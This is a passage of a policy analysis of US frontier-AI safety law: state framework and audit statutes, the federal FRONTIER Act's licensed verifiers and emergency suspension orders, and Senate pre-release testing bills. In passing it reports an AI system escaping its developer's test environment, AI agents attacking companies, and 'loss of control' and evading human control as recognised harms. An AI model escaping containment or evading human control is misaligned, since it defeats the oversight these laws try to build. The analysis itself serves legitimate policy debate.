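Both models pose the same danger to the public, but only the first developer has broken the law. The second must still publish the change it made, so employees, customers and legislators can see it and object, whereas before 2026 a company could abandon a safeguard without telling anyone. Its release report must also state how involved outside evaluators were.

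Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can replace an easily enforced promise, such as "outside testers will examine the filters before release", with "we will consider outside testing where appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. Companies also rewrite thresholds close to a release. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, a month before it released Mythos 5, and these laws would allow such a change to a published framework.

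### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois went further than the other two states, with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

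The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor read documents on company premises and take no copies. It pays the auditor but can't tie the payment to the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest," so it's unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

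The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. It must also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can also request access, but the law provides for redactions in that case too. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that violates its own framework.

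Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026) interprets the Illinois requirement as an audit of compliance and of the controls that support it. An auditor can usually check from records whether a company did what the law and its own framework required, such as who approved the release, when, and after which tests. Judging whether those tests and safeguards are enough to keep the danger acceptably low is a different task, because the auditor must also decide how reliable the tests are and how much risk is acceptable.

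In the example from 2028, an Illinois auditor should report the first developer's missing test as a material deviation. The second developer could get a clean report, because its framework no longer promised the test. The auditor wouldn't have to consider whether releasing a model with untested filters was a mistake. The report on the first developer might appear more than a year after the release, because the audit is annual.

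An Illinois auditor could confirm that a company had assessed its risks as its framework required without judging whether the assessment was adequate. METR did judge adequacy in May 2026, when it found that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report didn't support the report's conclusion.

There are decent reasons for audits to start with compliance. Experts don't yet agree on what counts as adequate, and a private firm that decided this would in effect be setting public policy. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a test took place, but they might disagree about whether it was good enough. Still, an audit limited to compliance is only as demanding as the framework the developer writes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House draft under which licensed verifiers would assess both compliance and whether a developer's efforts to reduce catastrophic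 risk are adequate.

### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require any developer to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains them.

AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must be on to sell a "covered AI audit" in California from 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This is closer than the Illinois rule to what the researchers' open letter demanded of embedded evaluators, because it mentions business interests as well as financial ones. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that hold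 a state credential. Companies don't have to use an IVO, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, that law is mainly SB 53, which holds the company to its own framework. California's covered audits therefore judge compliance, as Illinois's do. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's author, Jerry McNerney, instead presents SB 813 as a framework for assessing potential safety risks.

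The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch," though neither is required yet.

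### The release bans that legislators gave up

California and New York both came close to restricting model releases directly. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, also by Scott Wiener. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it, and would have involved outside auditors. It would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

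Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also said it applied strict standards according to a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also starts from training compute. The main change is that crossing that threshold leads to a duty to publish a framework instead of a possible ban on release.

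New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included using a model, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so the ban would also have covered much internal use. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, a court order to stop the violation, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If a model acted on its own in a way that gave evidence of increased risk, that could have been a reportable incident even if no one was hurt.

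Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called the changes "certain clarifications," but the amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed the original text and replaced it with one close to California's. The amendment removed the ban and the injunctions and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

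Opponents had argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use of a product. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports the AI Alliance Association's view that the bill would curb open-source development and lead companies to withhold advanced models from New York. The concern about open models is serious, but the bill partly addressed it. A developer was responsible for harm caused by another person only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and better design or safeguards could have prevented it.

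A better objection is that "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little guidance in advance. Two companies with the same inconclusive biology tests could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. They would learn which was right only when a court ruled.

Supporters wanted to act before anyone was hurt. Unlike the present laws, a ban would have put the limit in the statute, so the second developer in the 2028 example could not have escaped it by editing its framework. The ban would still have been a weak barrier to release. The Attorney General would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable, and the bill gave that office access to a developer's safety protocol but not expressly to its test results. Unless someone inside the company warned it, the state would probably have sued only after the model was released.

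California also dropped smaller provisions from SB 53 before it became law. A July 2025 draft would have made developers publish their reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and barred them from using contracts to keep outside risk assessors from going to the Attorney General. Committee amendments that month proposed yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

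The lawmakers behind the three statutes don't think the laws are enough. When OpenAI unveiled Astra, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to slow development until safety research catches up, with independent parties verifying the slowdown. They appealed to the companies because none of the three laws lets a state order a slowdown.

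## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." No state official has this power. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. It would stop states from enforcing most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted on frontier AI.

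### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have run the system. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

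In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, called the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but opposed passing it as written. He expected courts to read its limit on state laws broadly. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the act might override a state rule on how chatbots treat children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

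Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the frontier safety bill on July 23. It narrowed the draft's limit on state laws and added the emergency power. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four cosponsors, two from each party. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed out in a statement from the Office of Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week.

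### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
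| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire a yearly compliance auditor and normally report on internal-use risks every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier |

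A developer reaches a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a start-up has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years but earned $40 million. It would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework, auditor or verifier, even if its models were among the most capable in the world. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but would put a developer in the top tier if it passed either test. That seems right, because the compute threshold already excludes ordinary companies with high revenue.

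King also objects that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. King would let officials adjust the threshold in either direction and would also cover any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

The bill defines a critical safety incident better than the state laws do. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would have had much more trouble arguing that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control," so a developer might still argue that it never lost control of a model that briefly left its test environment.

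### Developers still choose their own thresholds

Large developers would name their risk thresholds and explain how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, much as they do under California's SB 53. Unlike under SB 53, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them at least once a year.

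Minimum requirements could address a problem that Bullock describes in California. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework for its safety practices, and the state can't realistically demand more. A federal rule could require every framework to state which tests a company runs for biological weapons, what result would cross its threshold and what the company would do then.

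It's less clear whether the Under Secretary could set the threshold itself, for example by requiring certain safeguards for any model that gives novices real help in making a pathogen. The bill allows "minimum requirements" without limiting how strict they may be. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, calls the rulemaking power "narrow," and a developer would probably cite that in court. The summary also states that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the bill's section on frameworks omits this. Congress should fix the omission before a developer tries to exploit it.

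The Under Secretary would also need staff who understand frontier models. The June draft included funding for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out. It also authorizes no money for the new office, apart from registration fees to cover the cost of the register. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building this expertise now because it can't build it in a few months once a crisis begins. King, too, wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, so that licensing officials have reliable tests.

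### How the verifiers would work

California's system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is voluntary, but the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to retain one. To get a federal license, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep up with new technology and how it would check that developers fix problems. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

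Each very large developer would choose a licensed IVO, which would have a right to see unredacted records, examine systems and speak to staff. These rights are far stronger than those OpenAI gave Apollo Research. The IVO's work would cover internal use as well as release. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that wrongly withheld records could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

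The IVO would also have a harder task than an Illinois auditor, who mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. It would judge whether the framework and the company's monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

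Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Current tests can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 6% chance, so two honest IVOs could disagree. The definition also leaves open how to value lives and whether profits count as benefits. And because it weighs risk against benefit, a very useful model could pass at a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

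The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months. If it sent a report on June 1, the deadlines would be:

- **June 1:** The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
- **June 15:** The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
- **June 22:** The IVO has seven days from receiving that answer to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
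- **July 1:** The developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO concluded that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, perhaps because a model had developed a new ability, it would have to report this within seven days rather than wait six months. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

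But a developer could release a new model between two reports without waiting for the IVO to examine it. The developer would have to publish its own report on the model by the day of release, as in California.

### If a developer refuses a correction

Suppose the June 1 report concludes that a filter against dangerous biology requests fails too often. The IVO recommends limiting the model to vetted laboratories until the developer has retrained the filter. On June 15 the developer replies that it will neither limit access nor retrain the filter, because a competitor's model already answers similar questions. A week later the IVO calls that response inadequate but doesn't think a catastrophe is imminent.

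A developer that carries out none of an IVO's recommendations doesn't appear to break any rule. The bill requires it to describe the actions it has taken or intends to take, and an honest answer of "none" seems to meet that duty. The duties that carry a penalty include hiring an IVO, giving it access, answering its reports and publishing them, but not carrying out its recommendations.

A government lawyer could argue that the bill requires developers to take corrective action. It refers to "corrective action obligations," which suggests that its drafters thought they had created some. It also directs the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," but only IVOs hold licenses, so that provision may concern correcting an IVO's work. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but it would show only that the developer hadn't made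 the changes.

The best argument for treating a refused correction as a violation is that developers must follow their safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to adopt its IVO's corrections, refusing one would be a violation. The Under Secretary might try to use the minimum requirements to put such a promise in every framework. Bullock saw a similar gap in the June draft and doubted that courts would let an agency fill it with broad rulemaking. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the problem, but the July bill still doesn't require developers to adopt corrections. Congress could close the gap with a sentence requiring a developer either to make the correction or to satisfy the Under Secretary that another measure would work as well.

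A developer that refused would still have to publish at least a redacted version of the report, so journalists, customers and legislators could ask why it had ignored the advice. The bill protects IVOs, but not developers, from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so people harmed by the model could use the warning against the company in court. Meanwhile, though, the public could use the model with its faulty filter.

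### When the Secretary could stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the same threshold for catastrophic harm as California's law, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

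An order could apply to only some people or uses. The Secretary might withdraw a model from the public but let vetted vaccine researchers keep using it, or bar its release until a particular filter works. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by making small changes and renaming the model.

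The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip these steps by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for them.

Suppose the bill is law and an IVO determines on February 26, 2030, that an unreleased model gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, that its filters don't work, and that the developer plans to release it within days. The IVO has until March 1 to refer the matter, and the Secretary acts on March 1.

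| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order barring release. It takes effect immediately. |
| March 11 | 10 | The developer asks for an expedited hearing on the last possible day. |
| April 10 | 40 | The Secretary upholds the order, on the last day of the 30 allowed for a decision. |
| April 14 | 44 | The Secretary makes the full written finding and issues a final order. |
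| April 15 | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed if the final order hadn't replaced it. |
| July 13 | 134 | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary has renewed it. |

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision on a hearing request. In this example that would be April 17, after the 45-day limit has already ended the order. If the developer had asked for a hearing on March 3 and the Secretary had decided on March 20, the order would have lapsed on March 27 unless a final order had replaced it. A developer that wants the matter settled quickly therefore has reason to ask early. If it didn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order as soon as the 10 days had passed.

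By July 13, the Secretary would have to decide whether the model is still dangerous. Each renewal of the order requires a new finding based on the facts at that time and lasts up to 90 days. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The developer could ask the Secretary at any point to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. If it had repaired the filters and the danger had passed, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

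If the Secretary had still not ruled on the hearing request by April 15, the provisional order would have lapsed with no final order to replace it, and the developer could have released the model. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. These limits protect companies from an agency that keeps a model off the market by delaying, but they could also let a dangerous model return because officials missed a deadline.

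### Burden of proof, courts and penalties

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. Anthropic says it got no such information when the government restricted Fable 5. But the bill doesn't define "adequate," and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so a developer would be asking the department that issued the order to rule that it was a mistake.

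Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. An emergency order as short as the 18-day controls on Fable could end before any court had considered whether it was justified, and if no final order followed, no court could ever consider that question.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would therefore need a reasonable explanation based on evidence, but a judge who merely disagreed with the decision would normally have to uphold the order. The losing side would have 30 days to appeal.

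This standard matters because evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive. A judge might uphold an order based on worrying but disputed biology test results, provided the Secretary had explained the concern. If the Secretary reviewed the same results and chose not to act, a judge would have little role, because the bill gives outsiders no way to demand an order.

Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over the full 90 days of a final order. The largest developers could survive that, but willful violations would also be crimes, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. Executives would be much less likely to risk prison than a financial penalty on their company.

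### The clause that binds the President

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried another route, the developer could sue. In September, Trahan urged the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill as an alternative to federal oversight that is "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

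The clause might not prevent another episode like the one in June, though. The Commerce Department could use its export powers again and say it was concerned about foreign access rather than catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the department's reason for acting.

The clause covers "any action" whose purpose or effect is to limit a model, so it might apply to informal pressure, such as the White House's request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6. But a company that has agreed to such a request is unlikely to sue over it. The President could still influence emergency orders, because he chooses and can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce.

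### Whether an order would come too late

An IVO could conclude that a developer's safeguards are inadequate months before anyone could call the danger imminent. Until then, officials would know about the problem but couldn't require the developer to fix it. If they waited until the model had caused harm, they could take it offline, but that wouldn't undo the harm or recover weights that people had already downloaded.

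The bill's supporters can reply that an order can cover development and internal use, so the Secretary doesn't have to wait for a release. King also thinks that limiting government intervention to imminent risks leaves companies free to improve their own safety methods. That is a reasonable argument against having officials approve every change to a model, but a weak one for letting a company ignore a verifier that has found its safeguards inadequate.

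How early the Secretary can stop a model depends on how courts read "imminent." The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could stop a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon before anyone tried to use it for that. A developer would argue that this makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and that Congress would have omitted the word if it had wanted to cover every present risk. Courts could accept either reading. Under the narrow one, the Secretary would often have to wait until the danger was obvious.

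An IVO must refer an imminent risk, but the bill says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Only the very large developers would have an IVO watching for such risks. For other developers, officials would rely mainly on incident reports, the developer's own account of internal-use risks and what employees chose to tell them.

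The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection for those employees. The June draft protected people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered this too narrow because a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. California's whistleblower law would probably survive, since the bill overrides state rules on what developers disclose and report, but staff in other states might have no similar protection.

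### Who would do the verifying

A government that leaves verification to private companies risks getting lenient verifiers. Bullock argues that under the Illinois audit law, auditors may compete to cause the least trouble for the developers who choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would also let very large developers choose their IVOs.

Trahan's side argues that private verifiers would do the work better. Answering questions about the June draft, the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) described them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same kinds of technology as the companies they assess. King expects them to attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from government safety institutes. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments set the goals and licensed private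 regulators compete to meet them.

King also argues that developers will avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. They may, but they could equally avoid one that is thorough and strict. Competition would improve quality only if the Under Secretary stopped lenient IVOs from winning clients.

The licensing rules give the Under Secretary a good way to do this. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Leniency would put the IVO's whole business at risk. This threat matters more because people harmed in a catastrophe could hardly ever sue an IVO, since they would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

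The rules on payment are weaker than they should be. The bill bars large developers from making a compliance auditor's payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It sets neither rule for IVOs, whose judgment matters far more, but tells the Under Secretary to write their conflict-of-interest rules. These might well include both bans, but a future Under Secretary could relax them. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs were independent and numerous enough.

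There may not be enough independent verification organizations (IVOs) for some time. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the market for them will take years to set up. State governments have little experience to offer. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Virginia has passed a law on IVOs, but it only requires officials to study whether such a system would work.

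The bill partly allows for this. Only very large developers need an IVO, so the first few licensed organizations might be enough, and they could subcontract specialized work. Developers would have up to a year to hire one after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO that could take on a client. This protects companies from a duty they can't meet, but it would delay outside verification. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28. If the first license came at the end of that year, a developer could wait until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

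### What states would lose

The limits on state law would apply as soon as the bill passed. States could not adopt or enforce rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits and verification, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. This indicates that the sponsors meant to override laws already in force, though a state might argue that the word "new" protects them.

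In the example above, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules in March 2027, while developers would have until March 2028 to publish their first federal frameworks. One endorser quoted by Capitol Releases asks Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements are ready. That change would be easy to make and would remove the worst of the problem.

ARI also objects that the limits would be permanent, whereas those in the June draft would have expired after three years. It fears that courts could apply the limits to laws protecting patients and consumers from unsafe AI. To guard against this, the bill would let states keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and rules for their own purchases. But a state safety law aimed at developers could still lead to a long court fight over whether it concerned catastrophic risk.

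Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) had already asked Congress to remove the June draft's limits on state law. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill had failed after the White House called it "unfixable." According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing the core of that bill.

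The case for a national standard is strongest where state rules would conflict. King warns that contradictory requirements could force a company to offer different products in different states, or leave it unable to operate at all. The laws in California, New York and Illinois haven't created that problem so far because they share much of their wording. Companies mostly face the much smaller burden of duplicate paperwork and different deadlines.

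In return, a state attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. Penalties would reach $1 million a day for each violation, and courts could order a developer to comply, which the state laws don't provide for. King quotes Bullock, who had opposed the June draft, as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

The limits also seem to leave states the power to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature voted to do in 2025. Such a ban isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reporting, so it might survive, although developers would certainly challenge it. A state couldn't, however, require developers to get a safety certificate before releasing a model, because the bill overrides state approval requirements.

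### The bill's prospects in the new Congress

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that he and other House Republicans still hoped to approve the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. If the FRONTIER Act isn't law by then, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

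Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so Trahan has less need to compromise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also set rules on disclosing and auditing recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop more advanced AI with little human involvement.

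The largest change is that the federal rules would become a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary containing this change on November 19, but not the full text. A state could, for example, require incident reports within 48 hours, while California's 15-day deadline would give way to the federal 72 hours.

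Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but give auditors less access to a company's records. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective." Unless the new text specifies who decides, courts probably would, after companies had argued for years that they didn't have to comply.

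A minimum standard would meet the main objection from state legislators, but it would remove much of the reason for industry and Republicans to support the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in frontier safety rules in both parties but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and will be far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

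## Bills that would let government hold or block a release

The FRONTIER Act would leave a release to the developer unless officials found an imminent catastrophic risk. Other bills in Congress would involve the government sooner, either by having officials examine a model before the public can use it or by letting them block it without proof that a catastrophe is imminent. Some of these bills would give officials time to test a model but wouldn't require the developer to get permission to release it.

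| Proposal | What triggers it | Who checks | What could stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Developing an advanced AI system | Energy Department | Failing to take part in testing or hand over materials | Release, once the developer has taken part |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Putting a frontier model on the market | National Security Agency (NSA) | Only a failure to give access, which brings fines | Release after 21 days |
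| Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act | A first release or a substantial modification | NSA | Failing to carry out the NSA's recommendations | Release after 30 or 60 days |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Having one of the most capable models | Still in dispute | A government decision that the model is unsafe | Release |

### Energy Department tests that nobody has to pass

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, comes from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would bar anyone from releasing an advanced AI system without taking part in an Energy Department testing program and giving the department the materials it asks for, such as code, training data and model weights. It would not require the department to approve the system before release. Violations would carry a penalty of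 at least $1 million a day.

Under S. 2938, the department would run classified tests, with testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would then send the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. The bill attaches no consequence to the findings, so the government could not block a release. Even if the report concluded that a model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, the developer could release the model the next day.

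Officials might still be able to hold a model back, because the bill doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part and sets no deadline for the tests. The department could argue that a company that releases a model halfway through testing has stopped participating. The company would reply that it had done everything the department asked. If the department won, it could delay a release indefinitely without having to show that the model was dangerous. An explicit veto with a deadline would be better for developers.

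The ban also has no start date of its own, but the department would have 90 days to set up the program. A company ready to release a model in the first week couldn't yet join the program, and the bill leaves unclear whether the company would have to wait.

The ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so officials couldn't order a company to stop using a model internally. The duty to take part starts earlier, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it has taken steps to begin training an advanced system. Officials could therefore demand the weights of a model used only internally and fine the company for refusing.

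Hawley and Blumenthal left the question of a veto for later. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including certification and licensing requirements. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting evidence before writing rules made some sense when Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, but the case for waiting is weaker after a summer in which AI agents attacked real companies. Like the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 will expire on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

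### Three weeks for the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wants officials to see a model before anything goes wrong. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said in September, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

In July he had introduced S. 5061. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register a frontier model and give the NSA its weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 a day for as long as the model stayed available. The fine doesn't depend on what the NSA finds, so a developer that complied could release the model after three weeks even if the results were bad.

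Three weeks, or 15 business days, is also shorter than the 20 business days or more that the voluntary standard among evaluators calls for. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could afford if it badly wanted to avoid the review.

The bill's best feature is its coverage threshold (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers any model, or system combining several models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, regardless of how many operations were used in training. It also covers any model that someone could modify to reach that level. This would include a cheaply trained model with strong hacking skills, and perhaps a team of agents whose individual models were harmless. But a developer may have to decide whether the definition applies before anyone has run the tests needed to find out.

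Warner has also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports. It would give a safety board in the Commerce Department access to a model 45 days before release. Those 45 days include a little over 30 business days, enough for a serious evaluation, but access alone wouldn't give the board authority to block a release.

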